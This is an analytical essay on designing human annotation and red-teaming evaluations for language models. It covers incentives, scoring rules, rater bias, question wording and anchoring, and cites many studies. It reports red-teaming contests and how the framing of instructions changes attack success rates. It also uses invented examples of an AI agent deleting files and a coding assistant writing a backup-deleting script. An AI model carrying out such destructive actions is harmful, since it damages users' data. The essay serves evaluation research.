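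The low overall rate could be explained by contestants submitting doubtful entries in the hope of winning points, which risks little unless the judges deduct points for failures. But contestants may also have sincerely disagreed with the judges about what counted as a flaw. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports a success rate of 76 percent for faulty maths and 45 percent for legal misinformation. This difference fits the second explanation, because contestants can check a sum more easily than a point of law, but the models may also have been worse at maths.

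The time limit also favours flaws that are quick to find over subtle ones, since anyone who tried all 21 tasks had less than two and a half minutes for each. The number of flaws found in such a contest therefore depends partly on its rules.

The 2024 contest worked differently. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, for cash bounties. To win one, they had to show that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* says that the contest aimed to find major flaws instead of one-off tricks, and offered a grand prize for the best single submission. The grand prize gave contestants a reason to spend time on one good report.

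The panel that awarded the bounties came from OLMo's own safety programme. When the panel accepted a flaw, the hackers gained and the panel had to admit that the model's documentation was incomplete. The panel wasn't necessarily too strict, since a safety team may well want to find flaws, but the two sides' motives may not cancel out. To check whether the panel was too strict or too lenient, an outside judge could rate a random sample of the reports without knowing the panel's decisions.

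### When attackers rate their own attacks

In the Anthropic exercise, red-teamers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and they rated about 35 percent of their attacks as successful. Their pay didn't depend on these ratings, so they had less reason to exaggerate than a contestant does. They also didn't know which version of the model they were attacking, so they couldn't favour one safety method over another.

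Ganguli and colleagues then had three other people rate 1,000 of the attacks. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Among all four raters, including the attacker, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 after reducing the ratings to success or failure. Without the attacker, the success-or-failure kappa was 0.55.

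Attackers agreed with reviewers somewhat less than reviewers agreed with each other. Four people form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If chance agreement is about the same in every pair, an average kappa of 0.49, with 0.55 for the reviewer pairs, implies roughly 0.43 for the pairs with an attacker. This gap doesn't show that attackers exaggerated, because kappa would also fall if they were too modest. Attackers also knew what they had been trying to achieve, and most came from a different online marketplace from the reviewers, which could also have lowered agreement. Detecting exaggeration would require comparing the average ratings that attackers and reviewers gave the same attacks.

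One of the exercise's main findings depended on which rating was used. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size, but scores from an automated harmlessness model showed the models trained with human feedback becoming harder to attack as they grew. Those scores weren't fully independent of the attackers, since the automated model had learned from their choices of the more harmful of two replies.

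Researchers now leave most such judgments to machines. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 13 used human annotation, while 39 used specified classifiers and 35 used language models as judges, with some papers using several methods. A bounty can't bias an automated judge, but the researcher who picks the judge may want a high or a low success rate. Eight automated judges scored the same 1,040 responses, and the resulting success rates for the two models tested ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. With one judge's five-point scores, the rate was 4.6 percent if a score of 3 counted as success and 1.3 percent if only the top score did. Nothing suggests that researchers chose the judge or the cutoff to get the rate they wanted, but they could. Fixing both before seeing any results would remove that opportunity.

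### Why paying for accuracy may not be enough

If someone can later check the answer, a developer can pay people for honest probabilities. A scoring rule sets the payment based on the stated probability and the outcome. A proper scoring rule pays best, on average, when people state what they believe. According to the manual's bibliography, Bruno de Finetti presented one such rule, the quadratic rule, in 1962 as a way to encourage honesty.

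Suppose a red-teamer believes that an attack has probability p of working when someone else tries it, and reports the probability q. The quadratic rule pays

score = 1 − (x − q)²,

where x is 1 if the attack works again and 0 if it doesn't. The average payment the red-teamer can expect is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it costs nothing when q = p. Now suppose that attacks that look more reliable earn a larger bounty, worth k times the reported probability. The red-teamer does best by maximising kq − (q − p)². Setting the derivative, k − 2(q − p), to zero gives

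q = p + k/2.

With k = 0.2, someone who believes 0.60 reports 0.70. The exaggeration costs 0.01 in accuracy pay and earns 0.02 in extra bounty. Because the cost grows with the square of the exaggeration while the bounty grows in proportion to it, even a very small side payment changes the report. Everyone who believes 0.90 or more reports 1, so the developer can't tell their beliefs apart.

Raising the accuracy payment reduces exaggeration, but slowly. If the developer multiplies the payment by B, the exaggeration falls to k/(2B). Suppose the bounty rises by $500 as the reported probability goes from 0 to 1. To keep the exaggeration down to 0.02, the developer would have to multiply a $1 accuracy payment by 12,500, putting $12,500 at stake on every report. Basing the bounty on someone else's test of the attack would be far cheaper. Staël von Holstein and Matheson similarly doubted, from experience,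 that scoring rules would have much effect, because the rewards people see in their own organisation are usually much stronger. An analyst who knew k could subtract k/2 from each report, but people differ in what they stand to gain and may not disclose it.

Giving a prize for the best score also undermines a proper scoring rule's incentive to report honestly. If everyone thinks an event has a 70 percent chance and the others report 0.70, a contestant who reports 1 will beat them all 70 percent of the time. The bonus in the greenhouse gas experiment made no difference, but it went to the top tenth of participants, so the result is weak evidence about proper scoring rules.

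### Experts who know who hired them

People may favour one side even when their pay doesn't depend on the answer. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested this with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They recruited experienced practitioners by offering a two-day workshop in exchange for paid consultation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The researchers paid 108 experts to review the same offenders' files and score each offender on two standard risk measures. They led some experts to believe that the defence had hired them and others to believe that the prosecution had.

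Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate the offender as riskier than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the side made no difference. In real trials, lawyers could produce such a gap by hiring experts who already agree with them, but here the researchers decided which side each expert worked for.

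*Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the gap between experts paid by opposing sides was much larger on the more subjective of the two measures. This is a worry for AI evaluation because rating how harmful a reply is also leaves plenty of room for interpretation. An annotator may know whose model they are rating, and a red-teamer may work for the developer or for an organisation that criticises it. The experiment shows that payment from one side can bias experienced professionals towards that side. It doesn't show how large the bias would be among annotators who earn a few dollars an hour and have much weaker ties to the client.

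It also suggests that the manual's open conversation about motives may not uncover them all. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie says that people talk about hired guns but "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". An expert who sincerely feels neutral will say so when asked. Staël von Holstein and Matheson accept that people may be unaware of their motives, and note that a biased answer alone doesn't show whether a motive or a mental shortcut caused it.

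Montibeller and von Winterfeldt write that "all motivational biases in decision and risk analysis are hard to correct". They also put two cognitive biases, anchoring and overconfidence, among the hard cases, but they consider some other cognitive errors easy to fix. Most people who rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone will change their answer once someone explains the logic, but explaining logic doesn't change a person's interest in the result.

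### Taking away the reason to misreport

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest several ways to reduce motivational biases, including bets, scoring rules, experts with opposing views, incentives and accountability. Their review doesn't test these remedies, and it found only anecdotal evidence of bias towards a preferred option. The case for the measures below therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how incentives work.

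Blinding has the most direct support. In the forensic experiment, the experts' belief about who had hired them caused the gap, so experts without that belief should not show it. A developer can hide from raters which company made each reply, and from whoever rates severity the red-teamer's identity and possible bounty. Blinding will sometimes fail, because a model may name itself or have a recognisable style. It also cannot hide from red-teamers that they are supposed to find flaws, so it is better to let them search as eagerly as they like and have someone else rate what they find.

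Hidden test items, whose answers the developer already knows, discourage careless work if the penalty for failing them is large enough. Suppose that reading an item properly takes 10 cents' worth of an annotator's time, that one item in 20 is a test, and that not reading lowers accuracy on tests from 90 to 50 percent. Not reading an item then raises the chance of failing a test by 2 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed $5 for careful reading to pay. A penalty that large also makes annotators more anxious to guess what the developer thinks. This does little harm if the tests have clear factual answers, but if they are matters of taste, annotators will learn to imitate the developer.

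For questions without a known answer, peer-prediction payments reward agreement with other annotators but subtract the agreement expected by chance. Suppose an annotator has spotted a subtle error in a reply. Annotators report errors in 10 percent of replies overall, but 30 percent would report one in this reply. One version pays 1 point if the annotator's report matches a colleague's report on the same reply, and deducts 1 point if it matches that colleague's report on a different reply. Reporting the error earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points on average, while keeping quiet earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so the annotator earns more by reporting honestly.

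Peer prediction rewards agreement above chance, but any cue that all annotators can see will also produce such agreement. If everyone rates long replies as better, or accepts the machine's suggested label, they earn the reward without giving their own judgment. Peer prediction can therefore help against the fear of being in the minority, but it does not remove a shared anchor.

One way to hold annotators accountable is to ask them to explain some of their ratings to a reviewer. This works best if they don't know the reviewer's opinion, because otherwise the easiest rating to defend is the one the reviewer already agrees with.

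### When an interest is legitimate

An annotator's personal interest in the answer isn't always a bias. Coyne's paper shows why by separating three roles that annotators can play. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree.

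Applied to motives, the three roles give different verdicts on the same interest and the same pay rule:

| Annotator's role | Personal interest in how the system behaves | Pay for agreeing with the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | A bias, unless the designers share it | Fits the role |
| Giving evidence about facts | A bias, though personal experience may be useful | Distorts the answer wherever the designers are wrong |
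| Giving evidence about a community's views | Part of what the developer wants to measure | Hides disagreement |
| Holding authority | Legitimate | Defeats the purpose |

Suppose an annotator with a disability rates jokes about disabled people. If the question is what company policy allows, her wish to see fewer such jokes is irrelevant. If the question is whether the jokes would hurt people like her, she probably knows more than the designers do. If she belongs to a panel that decides how the system should behave, she may vote to protect herself, as any citizen may, but a side payment for voting a certain way would still be a bribe.

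For annotators to have authority, Coyne says, they must be a random or representative group, and the designers must usually have agreed to give them a say. Paid crowdworkers seldom meet the first condition. In the Anthropic exercise, about two-thirds of the red-teamers who answered a survey had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population. Most annotators today are therefore better seen as extending the designers' judgment or giving evidence, and in those roles a stake in the result needs more scrutiny.

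The developer also has motives to misreport. Coyne warns that a company could keep only annotators who agree with it but present them as independent, making them seem partly responsible for harm that is the company's responsibility alone. OpenAI's screening rule was at least consistent with its researchers' stated aim of aligning the models to their own preferences. The same rule would be indefensible in a project that claimed to measure what the public finds offensive.

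Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and designing the process for each around the annotator role that suits it. A single project may therefore need several pay rules. Annotators who check facts could earn a bonus for answering hidden test items correctly, while those who report what they personally find offensive should earn the same whatever they answer.

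## Defining the question so that annotators judge the same thing

Annotators with no reason to misreport can still disagree because they understand the question differently. If one reads "harmful" as "dangerous for this user" and another as "offensive to somebody", averaging their labels mixes answers to two different questions. The interviewer and the expert agree on what the question means in the structuring phase of the probability-encoding interview, before the expert gives a number.

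### How an interviewer pins down a quantity

Staël von Holstein and Matheson use the price of wheat in 1980 as an example of a quantity that fails the clairvoyance test. Even a clairvoyant who knew every fact would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on which date, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or the selling price. They replace it with the closing price of 10,000 bushels at the Chicago Commodity Exchange on 30 June 1980. Their revision still omits the kind of wheat, though an appendix to their manual repeats the example with durum wheat. An annotation team should also expect to need several drafts of its question.

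Some quantities depend on a condition that the expert has to guess. For example, sales of a new product may depend on whether the main competitor launches something similar. The interviewer then asks for two judgments, one assuming the competitor launches and one assuming it doesn't, so that the expert doesn't have to blend the two cases.

The expert also chooses the scale. Someone who thinks about oil in barrels shouldn't have to answer in gallons, because the interviewer can convert the answer afterwards. Rating scales are harder, since no formula converts one annotator's 3 into another's. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), so they seem to have been using different parts of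 the scale. A described example for each point would give annotators a common standard, although the examples could also act as anchors.

Finally, the interviewer asks what the expert is taking for granted. In the manual's sample session, the marketing man objects that he can't estimate sales without knowing whether management will approve the machine and whether it will work. He and the interviewer agree to assume a working, field-tested machine that goes on sale early next year, and to count only domestic sales. They can also leave some conditions uncertain. In another example, about a programme's budget, the interviewer rules out a major reorganisation but tells the expert to treat staff changes as uncertain.

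### Rewriting "Is this response harmful?"

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to lose weight quickly before a wedding, and the reply sets out a five-day water fast. The table shows how a developer might rewrite the question that annotators answer about the reply.

| Draft | What the clairvoyant would still ask |
|---|---|
| Is this response harmful? | Harmful to whom? |
| Will it harm the person who asked? | Who is that, and what counts as harm? |
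| If the next 1,000 adults to ask this on the free public app get this reply, how many will go to hospital within 30 days because they fasted? | Should I count people who would have fasted anyway? |
| How many more will go to hospital than if the reply had only advised them to see a doctor? | Nothing, but nobody will run the comparison. |
| Will at least four of five emergency doctors on a named panel, working separately, put that number at five or more? | Nothing, and the developer can ask the panel. |

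The third draft specifies access to the product as well as people, because the same reply could be much safer in a product that only clinics can use, where a doctor supervises the fast.

The fourth draft is well defined but still hard to answer, because annotators have to guess who is asking. In an invented example, two annotators agree that the reply would send 1 in 1,000 healthy adults and 50 in 1,000 adults with diabetes to hospital. If one thinks 2 percent of the people asking have diabetes, the overall rate is about 2 in 1,000. If the other thinks 20 percent do, it is about 11 in 1,000. With a cutoff of 5 in 1,000, they give opposite labels even though they agree about the dangers of fasting. The manual's remedy is to ask about each group separately and get each group's share from a better source than annotators' guesses.

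The last draft can be checked only because it is now a question about the panel's opinion. If the doctors overestimate the danger of fasting, an annotator who judges it correctly will be marked wrong.

Some parts of the question can't be made factual. The developer can't determine from facts alone whether the cutoff should be five, or whether to count hospital visits but ignore a relapse into an eating disorder. Even a clairvoyant couldn't say how many hospital visits would outweigh the benefit to adults who wanted the information and used it safely.

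*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. The reply should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing anxiety. An annotator who puts accuracy first might prefer a reply that mentions a brain tumour, while one who puts avoiding anxiety first might prefer a reply that says to relax and get some sleep. Even a clairvoyant who knew the diagnosis would have to ask which aim mattered most. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the same point about written rules such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech", which don't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

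Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. But legal precedents develop case by case, which gives others time to review and correct them, while a preference label records only which reply the annotator preferred. A developer could bring annotation closer to legal practice by asking annotators to mark which principle decided a difficult case.

### How much disagreement comes from the question

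"Helpful" is as open to interpretation as "harmful". According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Asking each annotator the same question twice won't reveal these differences, because each can use the same interpretation both times. The developer has to ask annotators what they took the word to mean, or replace the question with separate ones about accuracy, comfort and practical use.

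Annotators can help find such gaps. During a pilot, a developer could add a button marked "I'd need to know more" and a box for saying what. This would work as a crude clairvoyance test and also spare people from inventing a preference. According to the same paper, survey answers shift dramatically when respondents can say "I don't know".

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, investigated whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the annotators or the format of the task. They had 33 graduate students label 720 conversations, each with two possible replies. In one format, students rated the quality of each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better reply and said how much better it was. Two students labelled each item in both formats, at different times and in a different order. The researchers deliberately left "quality"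 undefined to allow different interpretations.

Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, so the experiment does not support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. But the students disagreed about different items in the two formats. Around a tenth of the items in each format produced a large disagreement, and the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets and chance would give a little over 0.1.

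The students weren't very consistent across formats either. They favoured the same reply in both formats 60 percent of the time, while two different students using the same format agreed 54 to 59 percent of the time. The gap is wider after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.50 versus about 0.4), but changing the format still seems to have changed many answers.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the items. This is plausible, but nobody judged the items twice in the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain some of the change. The experiment also provides little evidence about which people to hire, because it compared humans only with language models. Neither format defined "quality," so the experiment can't show whether a definition would have helped. It does give developers a reason not to discard items as inherently ambiguous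 after trying only one format.

### Unstated assumptions about the system

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that preferences depend on what annotators believe a system can do. For example, a short road along a cliff may be the best route for a skilled driver but a terrible one for a careless driver. They recruited 259 people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Before the comparisons, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third watched neither.

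People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In about two-thirds of random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

After attention checks and some random removals to equalise the groups, the analysis kept 138 participants and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. If the videos affected how confident people felt, excluding the other answers could have distorted the comparison. Watching a crash may also make people more cautious in general, whatever they believe about this car. Still, participants who saw the crash wrote more negative comments about the car's abilities, which fits the researchers' explanation.

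They also ran a simulation to test whether annotators' wrong beliefs about a system make training worse. A program learned to cross a grid with cliffs, using a simulated annotator's preferences. When the program never moved at random, it scored 7.9 points on average if the annotator expected perfect play and 3.5 if the annotator expected random moves half the time. When it did move at random half the time, it averaged −7.4 with the annotator who expected this and −8.5 with the other. Telling annotators about a system's known limits could therefore improve the trained system as well as make the labels more consistent.

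Annotators may also differ over whether to judge decisions or outcomes. A lottery win, for example, is a good outcome of what was probably a bad decision. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could be steered towards whichever standard the training algorithm assumes. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1, and reaching the goal added 50.

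One standard, partial return, counts only the points collected on the path. The other, regret, measures how far the path falls short of the best possible play:

regret = best total from the start − (points collected + best total from where the path ends).

Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from the goal, so the best total is 50 − 10 = 40. Path A takes three moves, picks up a coin and ends 11 moves from the goal, with −2 points so far and a regret of 40 − (−2 + 39) = 3. Path B heads straight for the goal and ends 7 moves away, with −3 points so far and a regret of 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0. With these numbers, the sigmoid formula from the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people who judge by points will prefer A 73 percent of the time and people who judge by regret will prefer it 5 percent of the time, so an algorithm that assumes the wrong standard will give wrong results when it interprets their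 choices.

The table shows whether each method significantly moved people's choices towards the intended standard.

| Method | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it on one task, then test on another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

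Displaying the numbers worked even though nobody told participants to use them, but a real developer doesn't know the true scores and so can't display them. Changing the question is far easier. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In a later experiment with some chance built into the task, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly moved people towards regret, which wasn't the standard the researchers were aiming for. With groups this small, the exact effects are uncertain, but developers shouldn't assume that a new wording will do what they intended.

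Getting people to follow the assumed standard didn't always improve training. When participants learned to judge by partial return, their choices matched that standard better, but the reward function trained on those choices led to good behaviour less often than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of partial return, which can make the true rewards hard to recover from the choices.

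In most language-model training, annotators compare single replies, and judging the outcome largely coincides with judging the decision. The distinction should matter more when annotators compare long records of an AI agent's work. An agent might delete files without a backup and happen to lose nothing important. The outcome is good but the decision was bad, and an annotator asked only "Which record is better?" can't tell which of the two to reward.

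### What red-teamers are told to look for

Red-teamers have to interpret their instructions before they can start searching. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. The instructions or their setting varied on thirteen dimensions, including the breadth of the risk area, the length of the text, the examples and definitions supplied, the participants' expertise, the time limit and the incentives. Some instructions were a single line, while others ran to more than 500 words. Two exercises that supposedly tested for the same harm could have almost nothing in common.

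The researchers then took five real sets of instructions written for people and adapted each to three risk areas: autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. For each area they wrote three versions of each set, one naming the broad area, one naming a narrower type of harm within it, and one naming a specific harm, which made 45 sets in total. A language model used each set to generate 100 attempts against each of five target models, or 22,500 in total, and another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

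| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad / narrower / specific risk | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long text | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with definitions of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The attackers were all models, so any effect on human red-teamers is an inference. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions lowered the success rate because formal descriptions of harm can trigger a model's safety refusals. If so, definitions may not lower the success rate of human attackers. Examples could plausibly help people too, by giving them a pattern to imitate, but might also anchor them on familiar attacks.

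The evidence is strongest for specificity, because the researchers varied it deliberately. Naming a specific harm rather than the broad area raised the success rate for psychological harm but lowered it for the other two subjects. Length, examples and definitions came with the original texts. There were only five of these, so some other difference between them could explain the results, and more attempts by the models would not rule this out. The main patterns did reappear when a more capable model carried out the attacks.

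A definition might lead red-teamers to fewer but more relevant flaws, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean the instructions are worse. Developers should therefore choose instructions that target the risks they want to learn about, and publish or at least describe them alongside the results. If nobody asked the red-teamers, whether people or models, to look for psychological harm, finding none is little reassurance.

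### Who gets to write the definition

A developer who tightens a definition may impose their own view and hide real disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which studied mental-health experts, attributes their disagreements to different clinical philosophies that averaging can't resolve. Suppose one clinician thinks a reply to a distressed user should give a crisis line immediately, and another thinks it should first keep the person talking. If the developer defines a good reply as one that opens with a crisis line, both clinicians will give the same labels, even though they still disagree about how to respond to the user.

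A definition can define away a question of values, but leaving the question vague doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to turn the conflicting labels into a result. In *DisaBench*, pairs of annotators disagreed about whether 143 of 525 prompt-and-response pairs were harmful or safe, and a fifth person decided those cases. The final harm rate was 23.6 percent, but it could have been anywhere from about 13 percent, if that person had called every disputed case safe, to 40 percent, if they had called every one harmful. One person's reading of "harmful" therefore had a large effect on the result. A written definition at least lets other people see that choice and object to it.

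Who defines the question also matters. Staël von Holstein and Matheson want the expert to help choose how to break a question down, and a developer could involve annotators and people the system might harm in that choice. This matters most when annotators are meant to represent a community rather than apply company policy.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* sensibly recommends clarifying the question when annotators interpret it differently, and preserving the disagreement when they interpret it the same way but value different things. For the fasting reply, this means asking annotators first to estimate the extra hospital visits under stated conditions, and then to say whether the chatbot should have given the reply. The developer can make the first question as precise as possible, but should report the full spread of answers to the second.

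It may be hard to tell which kind of disagreement a new definition has removed. A developer could run a pilot in which a random half of the annotators get the old question and the rest get the new one, then ask the second group whether the new wording excluded anything they considered harmful. If the second group disagrees less and few of them report an omission, the old question was probably unclear. If many report the same omission, the new definition is too narrow. The pilot would also supply some missing evidence, because none of the experiments above compared a vague question with one rewritten to pass the clairvoyance test.

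## Drawing out more evidence before the judgment

Annotators who understand a question the same way can still base their answers on whatever comes to mind first. In the conditioning phase of the interview, the interviewer gets the expert to consider more information before asking for probabilities. Staël von Holstein and Matheson see anchoring largely as a failure to look for other relevant information, so most steps in this phase are ways to search for it.

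### From a first impression to a moderate estimate

The interviewer first separates specific information about the case at hand from general information about similar cases. In an estimate of a new aircraft's maintenance cost, for example, the aircraft's design is specific information and the record of comparable aircraft is general information. Staël von Holstein and Matheson suspect that neglecting general information "may be the most important error in intuitive judgment".

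When the specific information is a single piece of news, the interviewer asks what the expert would have said before it arrived. In the manual's example, an analyst would have guessed 60 aircraft in a province before an intelligence report suggested a military build-up. He admits that such reports often make things look more serious than they turn out to be, and settles on 80.

In other cases the expert names a reference class, meaning a set of similar cases, and estimates its average and range. Kahneman and Tversky, in their appendix to the manual, use the example of a hardcover spy thriller set in Russia. Neither books about Russia nor thrillers would be a good class for predicting its sales, because the first includes economics textbooks and the second includes paperbacks. The class should be uniform but also familiar enough for the expert to know its average, and these aims can conflict.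 An expert who can't think of a class can instead guess what a competent colleague without the inside details would say.

The expert then gives a quick estimate and judges how well anyone could predict this sort of thing. The worse the predictability, the further the estimate should move towards the class average. The manual explains this in words, but a formula makes it easier to apply:

estimate = class average + w × (impression − class average),

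where w is the predictability, from 0 to 1. If the class average is 30, the impression is 80 and w is 0.4, the estimate is 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 50.

The difficulty is knowing w. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the expert, after reading two thrillers, could pick the one that will sell better. If an impression is the true value plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves, someone who picks correctly with probability p should use

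w = sin²(π(p − ½)).

Picking correctly half the time gives a w of 0, 72 percent gives 0.4, and 90 percent gives 0.9.

For a yes-or-no label, the class average is a base rate. Suppose 20 percent of reported attacks work when someone else tries them, and the transcript looks convincing for 90 percent of the attacks that work and 45 percent of those that don't. A convincing transcript then raises the chance that the attack works to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.36), or 33 percent, which is probably lower than most reviewers would guess.

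This step suits questions that have a correct answer. If an annotator reports their own taste, the average appeal of similar replies is no evidence of whether they like this one.

Even for factual questions, annotators probably shouldn't regress their own impressions. If w is 0.4 for one annotator, it is 0.94 for the average of 25 annotators with unrelated errors. When their impressions average 80, the best estimate is about 77, but the average would have been 50 if each annotator had regressed first. Storing the raw impressions and having an analyst regress the average once is safer. The analyst should regress it by more if the annotators share errors.

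Regression also hides extreme cases. With the same numbers, even an impression of 100 becomes 58, so a rule that sends every report above 70 for urgent repair would never apply. To decide which reports are urgent, the developer needs to know the chance that a report is severe as well as the best single estimate.

### One severity rating, step by step

Suppose a red-teamer gets a company's coding assistant to write a script that deletes backups, and writes "critical" at the top of the report. A reviewer has to predict the average severity score, from 0 to 100, that a panel will give after trying the attack. The answers below are invented.

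| Step | The reviewer's answer |
|---|---|
| Separate specific from general information | The script and the heading are specific; earlier reports of harmful code from this assistant are general. |
| Recall the reference class | Panels gave those reports 30 on average, mostly between 5 and 85. |
| Give a first impression and its source | 80, partly because of the word "critical". |
| Judge predictability | "I'd pick the more severe of two such reports 72 percent of the time." This makes w 0.4 and the estimate 50. |
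| List other relevant values | A similar script scored 25 last month, and one that deleted real files scored 70. |
| Suppose the panel gave 10, and explain it | The script needs administrator rights, which few users have. |
| Suppose the panel gave 95, and explain it | The script works from any ordinary account. |

The last two answers depend on which rights the script needs, and the reviewer can find that out by running it on a test account. If it fails without administrator rights, the reviewer might settle on 35. A reviewer can often check an explanation within minutes, while someone forecasting next year's sales can only imagine why sales might collapse. This difference may make the step more useful in red-teaming than in the work it was designed for, though that is an inference.

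Staël von Holstein and Matheson say that an interviewer who skips everything else should still ask for explanations of extreme outcomes. Explaining these outcomes also exposes assumptions. In one example, the interviewer asks an analyst to explain how there could be more than 200 aircraft, and the analyst realises that he had been ruling out fresh supplies from an ally. He and the interviewer then write that assumption into the question.

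### Does arguing against an anchor weaken it?

*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) is the best-known test of this idea. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German car mechanics and dealers and asked each what it was worth. He mentioned to half of them that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks, and to the other half that he thought it should sell for 5,000. He also told half of each group that a friend considered the price too low (for 2,800 marks) or too high (for 5,000), and asked them for arguments against it.

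| Average estimate in marks | Owner suggested 2,800 | Owner suggested 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Counter-arguments | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Counter-arguments cut the gap by two-thirds, from about 1.6 standard deviations to 0.5. The participants were experienced and had the car in front of them, so the result is encouraging for specialist annotators. But each group had only 15 people, and the reduction was barely significant (p < .04), so the true effect could be much smaller.

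Experts who heard that the friend found the price too high were also asked for arguments, so either the friend's opinion or the request could have changed their estimates. Among experts given the high price, those who listed more arguments tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.39). This suggests that the arguments mattered, although the correlation was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

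The second experiment is less encouraging. Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students to estimate the chances of two political events, such as Chancellor Kohl winning the next German election. The students first said whether each chance was above or below a number, either 20 or 80 percent, that they had been told was random. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, others listed three that it wouldn't, and the rest listed none.

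Arguments for the event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, by about half a standard deviation each way. The gap between estimates made after high and low anchors did not change significantly. Students who argued against a high anchor gave estimates 0.38 standard deviations below those of students who argued against a low one, so the arguments seem to have more than cancelled the anchor. With about ten students per group, this reversal could be due to chance.

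On this evidence, arguing against an anchor shifts judgments away from it, which helps only if the shift is about the right size. Mussweiler and colleagues note that the method can make an accurate judgment worse. In pre-annotation, many of the suggested labels are right, so annotators who had to argue against every suggestion would probably reject more correct labels as well as more wrong ones, without getting better at telling them apart. Asking for one reason to accept and one to reject seems safer, but neither experiment tested it.

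### Warnings and prizes

Telling annotators not to let the suggestion influence them would be much easier. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tried seven versions of this warning on 408 students who knew little about the question. The students copied down an arbitrary ID number, said whether it was higher or lower than the number of doctors in the local phone book, and then estimated the number of doctors. The warnings differed in how specific they were and when students received them.

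Students who saw no ID number guessed 219 doctors on average. Those warned before the comparison that a large number would push their estimates up still guessed between 487 and 539. One group averaged 745 before reading the warning, then lowered their estimates when given a chance to revise them. Even after revision, every group that saw the number stayed significantly above 219.

The warnings did have some effect. Students who were wrongly told that the number would pull their estimates down guessed 641, significantly more than those who were told the truth. People seem to have corrected in the direction the warning implied without knowing how much to correct. They also didn't know whether the anchor had affected them, since those who reported no influence still guessed 365. Asking annotators whether the suggestions swayed them is therefore a poor check.

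This casts doubt on part of the conditioning phase. When an expert seems to have started from a plan or a target, the interviewer is supposed to warn that people who adjust a value rarely adjust enough. This warning gives the direction of the error, much like the ones that fell short here. The interviewer does at least follow it with other questions, whereas a warning in the annotation guidelines has no such follow-up.

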